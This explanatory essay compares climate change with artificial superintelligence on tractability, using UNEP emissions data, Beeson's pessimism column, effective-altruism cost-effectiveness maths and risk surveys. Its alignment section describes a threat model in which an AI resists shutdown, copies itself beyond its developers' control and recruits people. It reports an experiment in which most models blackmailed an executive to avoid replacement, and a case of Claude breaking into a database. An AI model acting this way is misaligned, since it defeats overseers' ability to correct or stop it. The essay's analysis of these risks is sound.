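# Climate change and artificial superintelligence: which is more tractable, and is pessimism justified?

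## The two problems and the argument for pessimism

Climate change is the rise in the Earth's average temperature caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), which does not yet exist, would be artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on global risk often compare the two. Both could harm people everywhere, companies and governments profit from fossil fuels and from AI development, and restraint by one country achieves less if others carry on.

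People usually contrast the two problems by saying that scientists understand climate change and know how to limit it, though governments have only partly acted, while experts on artificial superintelligence (ASI) disagree about the danger and about whether anyone has a remedy. A remedy here means a measure that would remove or greatly reduce a danger if people took it, whether or not they are willing to. Some conclude that climate change is more tractable, meaning that a given proportional increase in effort would solve a larger share of the problem. Others conclude that pessimism about both is justified. The political scientist Mark Beeson makes a short, fairly complete case for pessimism in a newspaper-style column that contains most of the disputed ideas.

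### How greenhouse gases warm the planet

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation, an invisible form of light. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air, let infrared through. Carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and water vapour absorb it and send part of it back down. With more of these gases in the air, the surface must get warmer before the planet loses as much energy as it receives.

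The basic physics of climate change dates from the 1850s. As Chown recounts in *In praise of the greenhouse effect* (2026), the American amateur scientist Eunice Foote left sealed glass tubes of different gases in the sun in 1856. The tubes of carbon dioxide and water vapour grew markedly hotter. Three years later the Irish physicist John Tyndall showed that the heat came from infrared given off by the ground, not from visible sunlight.

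Much of the CO2 from burning fuel stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends mostly on the total emitted so far rather than on any one year's emissions. As a rule of thumb, every five years at the current rate add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the summary of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report for 2026, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Cutting emissions therefore slows warming, but stopping it requires net zero, the point at which people remove as much CO2 from the air as they put in. In the most ambitious pathway that UNEP still considers available, the world reaches net zero CO2 around 2050 and temperatures peak at about the same time.

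### Where the world stands against the Paris goals

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Warming has now reached about 1.4°C. Each country sets its own target in a national climate plan, and UNEP's annual report compares those plans and current policies with what the goals require.

The edition of 21 October 2026 puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The margin of error is 5.5 billion tonnes either way, so the apparent fall of about 0.1 billion since 2024 means little. Fossil-fuel emissions rose by 0.4–1.1 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but a drop in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires, cancelled the increase. Emissions growth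 has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, but UNEP considers it too soon to say that emissions have peaked. Over the past decade 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

UNEP projects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or about 2.6°C if governments deliver everything in their national plans. The second projection is 0.1°C higher than a year earlier. UNEP raised it because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and estimates of past emissions changed, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

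UNEP now regards a breach of 1.5°C as certain. Its most ambitious remaining pathway lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then brings it back to 1.5°C by 2100. Even with all the cuts that this pathway demands, the chance of holding the peak to that level is 66 per cent, and the chance of getting back to 1.5°C is about 50 per cent. The distance between these cuts and the pledges is large:

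| Cut in global emissions, relative to 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambitious path back to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% | 69% |
| Path that stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| National plans, with full delivery | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

Returning to 1.5°C also depends on removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air over the century, about eight years of emissions at the current rate. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this. Schumer argues in *What Are Net-Negative Emissions?* (2026) that net zero by mid-century is no longer enough to meet the 1.5°C goal, and that the world will have to remove more CO2 than it emits. Shah reports in *Five Facts You Need To Know* (2026) that Anne Olhoff, a lead author of the UNEP report, still believes countries can meet the Paris goals if they exceed their most ambitious targets.

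### Superintelligence, alignment and control

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. In December 2026 the leaders are the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind. As well as producing text, their models now work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps towards a goal with little supervision. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), Stéphane Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, gives the examples of booking flights, sending emails and running experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped to debug its own training. By December, models were writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. None of this amounts to superintelligence, but models that help to build better models, a process researchers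 call recursive self-improvement, could bring it sooner.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is difficult because engineers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its output scores well. A system might score well because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it has a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in tests. Chatonsky points out that no reliable scientific method yet exists for telling these cases apart in a highly capable system.

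In theory, a misaligned goal could lead to a loss of human control in a few steps. Suppose that a capable system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Almost any goal becomes harder to reach once somebody switches the system off or retrains it, so a system that plans well has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no hatred of people or desire for power. If it can write code and use the internet, it might copy itself to computers that its developers do not control, acquire money there, and persuade or pay people to do what it cannot do itself. Operators can often catch a present-day model that tries this, but an ASI would, by definition, be better than its operators at the planning involved. Chatonsky compares the outcome to people building a house on an ant nest, who bear the ants no malice but find them in the way. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction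 or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

There is some experimental evidence on the step about avoiding shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic placed sixteen frontier models from various companies in a simulated firm and threatened them with replacement. It gave them access to the firm's email, which contained personal information about the executive responsible. According to Chatonsky, a majority of the models tried to blackmail the executive. The result shows that current models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the situation to put the goal and the shutdown in conflict. It also provides little evidence about whether a model could succeed against people who were watching for it.

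The larger danger remains in dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years at 10–20 per cent. But the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the idea as a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public.

### Beeson's argument

Beeson is an adjunct professor at the University of Technology Sydney and Griffith University, and was previously Professor of International Politics at the University of Western Australia. His column, *From climate crisis to AI catastrophe*, appeared on the website Independent Australia and dates from around the time of COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. He disclaims expertise in both climate science and AI. He also writes with a good deal of irony and never sets the reasoning out in steps, so any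 numbered version is a reconstruction, and the conclusion in particular is one that he implies without stating it:

1. Scientists know the causes of climate change, and possible remedies exist.
2. Neither is true of superintelligence: people do not know what they are up against, and they have no remedy.
3. States do not cooperate at the speed and scale that such problems demand.
4. Ordinary people can do next to nothing to influence a global problem.
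5. Pessimism about humanity's collective future is therefore justified.

The claim about climate change depends on the idea of a remedy. Beeson mentions two: renewable energy could become too cheap to resist, or states could agree to phase out fossil fuels quickly. He adds that many leaders "studiously ignore" the options they have. That is consistent with the premise, since a remedy can exist even if nobody applies it. Adelle Thomas, vice chair of a UN scientific assessment of climate impacts, similarly told the Associated Press after the UNEP report, "We know what needs to be done." Tractability is a separate matter, which depends on how much of the problem further effort would solve.

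The question of a remedy also arises for superintelligence, along with deep uncertainty, which means that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that should produce them. Climate science has thermometers, satellites and ice cores, as Chatonsky observes, while AI has no such settled measurements. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein also discusses both subjects in terms of risk and uncertainty in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Beeson takes his account of the danger from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI research should stop until people understand the risks. Beeson does not make clear whether such a halt would itself count as a remedy, or how AI would cause the harm. He admits that he is not sure what an AI "escaping onto the internet" would mean, though in a later column,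 *AI data centre boom masks a far greater threat*, he cites a case in which Anthropic's model Claude broke into an outside database in pursuit of its task.

Beeson is pessimistic about states because the leaders of the most powerful and most polluting countries stayed away from COP30, some people make enormous sums from business as usual, and governments fear falling behind in AI. The later column adds a military reason. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, which would undo deterrence. He sees "absolutely no chance" of a moratorium on AI development.

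This premise concerns both cooperation between states and speed. Cooperation can fail because of free-riding, where a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. It can also fail in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each state would prefer to hold back if the others did but does not trust them to do so. As for speed, the two dangers may set different kinds of deadline. Climate change is largely a cumulative problem, in which harm grows gradually and every partial reduction helps. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence is a threshold problem, in which most of the harm depends on whether anyone builds it.

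In the column, the premise about ordinary people comes from friends who want Beeson to be less gloomy, and who ask what the point of alarmist articles is when readers can do so little. He replies "Good point" and suggests that this may be why so many people tune out. His friends treat the premise as a reason to stop voicing pessimism, but in the reconstructed argument it is a reason to be pessimistic. It resembles what philosophers call the inefficacy objection, that one person's action makes no difference to a collective harm and so is not morally required. However, Beeson's "next to nothing" allows for a small effect, and he draws no conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

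The conclusion depends on what pessimism means. It can be an expectation that things will probably go badly, or it can become fatalism, the belief that nothing we do can change the outcome. Beeson's closing joke, that humanity may not have to worry about climate change for much longer, fits either meaning. Chatonsky starts from almost the same contrast between a well-understood danger and a poorly understood one but ends with a proposal, so the contrast alone does not settle whether pessimism is justified. He would treat climate change as "the urgent certainty" and AI as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome. He wants a UN-sponsored scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The AI panel would report more often, perhaps every six months. Chatonsky expects the major AI powers and the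 companies to resist, and replies that building the IPCC was hard too.

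## What it means to call a problem tractable

People use "tractable" in at least four senses. They may mean that a technical solution exists, that the solution is politically feasible, that it can come in time, or that extra effort would produce a lot of progress. A problem can be tractable in one sense but not in another.

Climate change is more tractable technologically than politically. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lifetime cost of a unit of electricity fell by around 90 per cent for solar panels and 70 per cent for onshore wind between 2010 and 2024. Most new large renewable plants now cost less than new fossil-fuel ones. The public may not be the main political obstacle. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, a review by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites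 a 2024 survey in which 89 per cent of respondents wanted their governments to do more. Even so, governments' national plans fall far short of the cuts on UNEP's path back to 1.5°C, and no remedy, however cheap or popular, can now keep warming from ever passing that level.

For superintelligence, the main obstacle depends on the proposal. A worldwide halt to building more capable systems would require little new science, but Beeson sees no chance that governments will agree to one. Companies would probably adopt a cheap and reliable method of alignment, since customers want systems that do as they ask, but experts do not agree that anyone has such a method for superintelligence. Even a sound research programme would fail if it took thirty years and superintelligence arrived in ten.

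From here on, "tractability" means the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. I use this fourth meaning because it is the one that helps someone decide where to put more money or work.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The definition comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. According to the *ITN framework* entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky devised an informal version around 2013, while choosing causes for donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a quantitative one in late 2014. It splits the value of an extra dollar into three ratios:

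| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Multiplying the three factors cancels the share solved and the percentage increase, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The unit can be a year of one person's work instead of a dollar.

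Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, health agencies spend $100 million a year on it, and each 1 per cent increase in spending prevents 0.1 per cent of the deaths. An extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase, so it saves 1,000 lives.

The product equals good per dollar by definition, so the framework is useful only if people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Tractability is usually the hardest part because it requires a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Solving 0.01 per cent scores 0 and solving the whole problem scores 8, with every two points representing a tenfold increase. A 10 per cent chance of solving everything counts the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction. This matters for AI, where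 much of the research might achieve either a great deal or nothing.

How broadly people define a problem also affects how promising it looks. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is one of the best opportunities within global health. "Climate change" covers a very broad set of problems, some of which receive far less money than others.

### Why the next dollar is worth less

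To compare problems of different sizes, the framework needs an assumption about how progress depends on spending. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a thousandth of the cost.

In symbols, let *R* be current annual spending, *s* the share that each doubling solves, and *R*₀ the level of spending at which progress begins. The share solved is

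*S*(*R*) = *s* × log₂(*R* / *R*₀)

and the slope of this curve gives the share that one more dollar solves:

d*S*/d*R* = *s* / (*R* × ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × *s* / *R*

If *V* is the good that a complete solution would do, one more dollar does about 1.44 × *V* × *s* / *R* of good. With *V* and *s* fixed, this is inversely proportional to current spending, *R*, so an extra dollar does a thousandth as much good on a problem that already gets a thousand times as much money.

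There is some evidence for the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, as this assumption predicts. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern. Both areas contain many separate problems, and people tend to solve the easier ones first. Cotton-Barratt calls the rule a first approximation and expects it to fail at the very start and very end of a field. Early returns may be higher than the rule predicts, which would favour a young field such as AI safety.

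Alignment may be closer to a single hard problem than to a field full of separate ones. The essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a single problem as one that is completely solved once total spending reaches some threshold, *D*. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*, each doubling of spending has a roughly equal chance of reaching it. Expected returns then grow logarithmically with spending, even though the problem is either solved or not.

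### Climate finance and AI safety spending

Global climate finance was about $2.06 trillion in 2025, according to a preliminary estimate by Abraham and colleagues. The total includes public and private money and counts the full cost of wind farms, electric cars and heat pumps. Households put in about $332 billion in 2024.

AI safety, meaning work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, has no comparable set of accounts. The closest substitute is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the main philanthropic funders kept by Manifund, a website through which donors support projects. The entries total about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving in 2026, covers all the catastrophic risks it works on. The list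 also omits AI companies' safety spending and most government spending.

Suppose first that solving either problem would do equal good. Climate finance is about 1,100 times the AI safety total expected for 2026, so climate would have to be 1,100 times as tractable per doubling for an extra dollar to do as much good there as in AI safety. With the 2025 AI safety total, the factor is 3,600.

Doubling climate spending can solve at most the whole climate problem, so on the 2026 figure, climate comes out ahead only if doubling AI safety spending would solve less than about 0.09 per cent of the AI problem. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs to invest at least $6.2 trillion a year in climate by 2035, which is about three times present spending, or 1.6 doublings. If that investment solved the whole problem, which is a generous assumption, each doubling would solve about 63 per cent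 of it, and the break-even point for AI safety would fall to just under 0.06 per cent.

The assumption that solving either problem would do equal good matters as much as the spending figures. The break-even point is lower still if superintelligence is the graver danger. But if its expected harm is a thousandth of climate change's, work on the two problems is about equally valuable when they are equally tractable.

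The ratio also depends heavily on whose money counts. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion a year as of 2024:

| Climate money | AI safety money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All finance, 2025: $2,060 billion | Philanthropy, 2025: $0.57 billion | 3,600 |
| All finance, 2025: $2,060 billion | Philanthropy, expected 2026: $1.85 billion | 1,100 |
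| Philanthropy, 2024: $6–10 billion | Philanthropy, 2025: $0.57 billion | 11–18 |
| Philanthropy, 2024: $6–10 billion | Philanthropy, expected 2026: $1.85 billion | 3–5 |

Comparing only donations changes the tractability figure as well as the funding ratio, even if it seems fairer because a household that buys an electric car may only want a car. Doubling climate philanthropy would raise total climate finance by less than half a per cent, so it would solve far less of the problem than doubling all climate finance would. The smaller ratio strengthens the case for climate only if a donated dollar achieves much more than an average invested one. Counting all AI safety spending would also narrow the gap. If companies and governments brought the total to ten times the philanthropic figure, the ratio of 1,100 would fall to about 110.

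*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 essay, argues that two problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100, so a factor of 1,100 would be unusual. Its baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of the resources spent on it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling.

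The essay allows for exceptions, including problems that nobody knows how to start on. The mathematician Richard Hamming said his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or antigravity because they had no "attack" on them. Some people put alignment in this category. According to a comment under the essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If that is right, AI safety research could fall below even a break-even point of 0.06 per cent. Years of research without an agreed solution are some evidence for this view, but the evidence is ambiguous. Wu (2026) points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* that a failure may mean that the problem is hard or only that the approach was bad.

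### How 80,000 Hours ranks the two

80,000 Hours considers climate change more tractable but AI more pressing. It has put AI risks at the top of its list since 2016. In 2024 it moved climate change out of its top category and placed it alongside global health. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) merged the categories into a single ranking. By March 2026, power-seeking AI systems were first in the ranking and climate change was last, behind wild animal suffering and global health. The organisation says even the problems near the bottom are far more pressing than most of what people work on, and it wants society to spend more on climate change.

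80,000 Hours bases its view of climate change's tractability on our ability to measure emissions to see whether a policy is working, and on successes that can be copied, such as Britain's one-third cut in emissions per person since 2007. It concedes that progress on AI is much harder to recognise and that experts disagree radically about what to do, but it hopes that many small safety improvements will add up.

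Neglectedness and scale outweigh this advantage in its ranking. It counts about 1,000 people doing research on AI alignment and control, while climate finance was above a trillion dollars a year in 2024. It also considers climate change very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. The 2024 review reported that projected warming under current policies had fallen from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C. UNEP's latest figure of 2.8°C suggests that this improvement has since stalled, though the estimates may not be strictly comparable.

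One argument against starting a career in climate change now applies at least as strongly to AI. Johannes Ackva, who makes grants on climate, told 80,000 Hours that policy and technology might largely lock in the path of emissions within 10–15 years, before people starting their careers now reach their most useful years. But 80,000 Hours thinks that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can learn to do the full range of human tasks, could arrive by 2030. If it does, a student who is too late to help with climate change would also be too late to help with AI.

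The ranking depends on contested premises, which 80,000 Hours lists: that such AI may come soon and transform the world, that extinction matters enormously because it would prevent all future generations from existing, and that work with very uncertain results is worth backing. Without these premises, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. The ranking of climate change may also be out of date, because 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems.

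### Objections to the calculation

One could object that neglectedness should mean the gap between current and needed spending. By that measure, climate change is hugely neglected, since spending falls at least $4.1 trillion a year short of the 2035 figure. AI safety has no agreed estimate of need. The size of the gap matters for how much the world should spend in total, but less for where the next dollar does most, unless returns do not diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each dollar removes about the same amount regardless of past spending. Building solar farms is partly like this. But if the $4.1 trillion is spread evenly over the remaining climate problem, an extra $1 billion solves about 0.024 per cent of it. The same $1 billion would raise AI safety spending by about half, and would do better there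 if it solved more than 0.024 per cent of that problem. Logarithmic returns give a similar result.

Thresholds are a more serious difficulty. A commenter on the same essay observes that when COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have given an appreciable chance of success, because nobody can deliver vaccines to billions of people for that money. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Aligning a superintelligence may also require some minimum effort. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall in any of the ten doublings between $1 billion and about $1 trillion, so that each doubling of spending has a 10 per cent chance of success. If researchers then learned that the cost was at least $100 billion, the first six doublings would be worth almost nothing, except as a way to attract later funding. The assumption of logarithmic returns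 therefore depends on not knowing how hard the problem is, and anyone who claims to know that alignment is very hard cannot also make that assumption.

Money may also arrive faster than a small field can use it. Manifund's list has evidence for and against this. One programme with $1 million to give received 581 applications and funded 33, which suggests that many small projects need money. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, launched a call in September 2026 for founders to start new organisations, with grants that could exceed $200 million, so it evidently wants more places to put large sums. The formula implies that the field's threefold growth in a year cut the value of its next dollar by about two-thirds.

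Another objection is that some safety work may make things worse. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, which can attract investment and speed up the race to build stronger systems. According to another comment on the 2022 essay, Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker, said that almost all the AI governance proposals he examined were as likely to do harm as good. That is one person's judgement, reported second hand, but the expected value of safety work depends heavily on these odds. If a typical project has a 55 per cent chance of helping and a 45 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if it always helped. At even odds the value is zero, however neglected the field is.

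Funders worry that some AI safety grants could do more harm than good. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, set up an advisory panel of nine outside participants to review 30–35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. Climate work seldom has this problem to the same degree, because a fall in CO2 emissions is nearly always a good sign.

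Well-chosen climate gifts may also have leverage, meaning that they change how other people spend much larger sums. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Germany's solar subsidies in the 2000s, which created the world's largest solar market at the time and helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92 per cent between 2000 and 2020. If a donated dollar redirected $100 of other people's money to equally good use, the ratio of 1,100 would shrink to 11. But the German programme was a massive public expense, so it does not show that a private gift can achieve anything similar. AI safety donors can also fund lobbying and new organisations that attract further money, so only the difference in leverage between the two causes affects the comparison.

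The best remaining opportunities for climate donors are probably in neglected areas. Abraham and colleagues found that energy, transport and buildings received nearly 95 per cent of the money for cutting emissions in 2024. Industry received about $29 billion and waste about $10 billion, although both could cut emissions substantially. Industry's funding was only about 16 times the AI safety total for 2026, so an average for all of climate finance is a poor guide to what a well-targeted gift could achieve.

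### Whether the two compete for money and attention

Work on one problem need not come at the other's expense, though ranking them can suggest that it does. AI safety spending is too small to take much from climate finance as a whole. Even if every dollar expected in 2026 came out of climate budgets, the loss would be less than 0.1 per cent. But the AI safety total for 2026 equals roughly a fifth to a third of annual climate philanthropy, so a general shift among donors would be noticeable. Some donors support both, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to AI safety but added a climate round of $2–4 million in 2026. People's working time is harder to divide than money, and when 80,000 Hours turned its research towards AI, it had less time for everything else.

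Public concern may work differently from budgets. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems such as biased algorithms. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

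The experiments compared two kinds of worry about AI, so they are only indirect evidence about climate change. They also measured what people said after reading a few headlines, and months of heavy news coverage could have a different effect. A voter who worries about both dangers may still have to choose between candidates who each take only one seriously.

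## How well each risk is understood

Anyone who ranks the two problems needs an estimate of how much harm each could do. Researchers have produced estimates for both, often as a single percentage, but some have far more evidence behind them than others.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases in which the odds are known from calculation or long experience. A casino can calculate the odds of roulette from the design of the wheel, and a life insurer can predict roughly how many 60-year-olds will die next year because it has records of millions of others.

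People often agree on how something works but not on the exact numbers. Engineers may agree on how a bridge carries its load but be unsure how strong the steel is. They can state a range for its strength, and more tests will narrow it. Deep uncertainty, in which people disagree about the model itself, is harder to reduce. New evidence may not bring them closer, because each side interprets it with its own model.

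Climate scientists agree on the physics that links CO2 to temperature and argue mainly about the size of the effect, but there is no accepted model of how societies would cope with a much hotter world. With superintelligence, people disagree about nearly every question, from how soon anyone could build it to whether it would have dangerous goals.

### Warming and damage

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range (90% probability) of 2–5°C. For most of the previous four decades, the likely range had been about 1.5–4.5°C.

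Scientists narrowed the estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2, by combining several lines of evidence. They use satellites to study how water vapour and clouds respond to warmth. They compare the warming since the nineteenth century with the gases people have emitted, although air pollution has hidden part of the effect. They reconstruct ancient climates, such as the last ice age, when the air held less CO2. They also check which climate models best reproduce observed changes. A mistake about clouds would not affect how geologists read ice-age temperatures, so agreement between these methods is strong evidence. Some scientists still dissent, including James Hansen and colleagues, who put the figure at about 4.5°C.

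Estimates of damage vary more. Economists who add up losses in farming, health, energy and other sectors usually find that about 4°C of warming would cut output in 2100 by less than 10 per cent, compared with no climate change. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) extrapolated from how countries' output varies with temperature from year to year, and estimated a loss of about 23 per cent. Most economists expect people in 2100 to be several times richer than today, so even the larger loss would leave the average person better off than now.

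These models leave out war, mass migration and the collapse of states, because nobody knows how to model them well. Critics conclude that the estimates are of little use in judging the risk of catastrophe. Defenders reply that if harvests and incomes fall only slightly, there is little to set off a chain of disasters. But the models may find small losses partly because they ignore how trouble in one sector spreads to another.

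### Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that unlikely but extreme warming could matter more than everything else in the calculation. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, runs roughly as follows:

1. People have limited data on climate sensitivity, so they cannot be sure how quickly the probabilities fall away at high values. Averaging over that doubt produces a "fat tail", in which extreme values remain fairly likely.
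2. Warming reduces consumption. Suppose each extra degree cuts it by the same proportion, so that at warming *T* it is *C* = e^(−*γT*), where *γ* measures the damage.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists often set its value at *C*^(−*η*), where *η* measures aversion to hardship. At warming *T* the value is therefore e^(*ηγT*), which grows exponentially.
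4. To find what a guaranteed extra unit is worth in an uncertain future, multiply its value at each level of warming by the probability of that level and add up the results. If the probabilities shrink only as a power of *T*, such as 1/*T*⁴, the exponential outgrows them and the sum is infinite.

The chance of very high climate sensitivity depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C, in line with the IPCC's range. If the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on 3°C, the chance that it exceeds 10°C is about 1 in 230 million. If the chance of exceeding a given value instead falls with the cube of that value, it is 1 in 160. Researchers cannot easily tell these shapes apart with data from a single planet.

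Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little for the future. Weitzman did not recommend that. He made the answer finite by assuming consumption could never fall below some minimum, but the answer then depended heavily on the minimum he chose. He concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can look precise while leaving out what matters most.

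William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for climate economics, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, the value of consumption must rise without limit as people approach destitution, and society must be unable to learn of the danger and act in time. He also objected that the same reasoning would demand unlimited spending against asteroids and many other remote dangers. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, cite his paper as an example of overly simple economics. His point about asteroids is still hard to answer. The theorem gives no basis for ranking climate change against superintelligence, because the same reasoning applies to superintelligence, with even less data. His assumption that society can learn of the danger in time is more doubtful, since CO2 emitted before then stays in the air for centuries.

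### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

In 2022 Luke Kemp and ten colleagues published "Climate Endgame", a paper calling for research into how climate change could lead to societal collapse or even human extinction. They argued that too few people had studied such outcomes, but did not claim that they were likely. They also wanted the IPCC to produce a special report on the subject.

Part of their evidence came from a text-mining study, which found that IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify. Beard and Kemp suggest that this is because the Paris goals drew attention to 1.5°C and 2°C, hotter worlds are harder to study, and years of attacks by the fossil-fuel industry encouraged scientists to be cautious.

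Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, relied too heavily on a scenario with implausibly high emissions. Both sides may be right, because many studies feed extreme emissions into a model of crops or rivers, but few examine how hunger, migration and war might combine in a world that is 3°C warmer. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, which makes the extreme emissions scenario less relevant, but the interactions still matter at that temperature. As Beard and Kemp argue, 3°C might be manageable in a rich, cooperative world and catastrophic in one where states are already fighting and few people trust their institutions.

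### Why superintelligence has no observed frequency

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of attempts and failures from which to estimate the risk. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. Forecasters also cannot check their predictions, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as slow feedback on accuracy.

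Forecasters therefore rely on analogies to estimate the risk from superintelligence. Humans have invented thousands of technologies and none has wiped them out, which suggests the risk is very low. But when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, many large mammals there died out, which suggests the risk is high. Forecasters' estimates depend largely on which analogy they choose, and there is no agreed way to choose. Climate scientists have not seen global warming destroy an industrial civilisation either, but they can study past hot periods, droughts and the physics of heat.

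### What researchers and forecasters expect

The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe within five years if nobody took further action. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). Hurricane Katrina alone cost over $100 billion, so the result provides little evidence about extinction.

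The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a more demanding definition. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's forecast for 2100 was 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the second case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

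The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others were asked only about the chance of this happening because humans could not control AI. The medians were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording.

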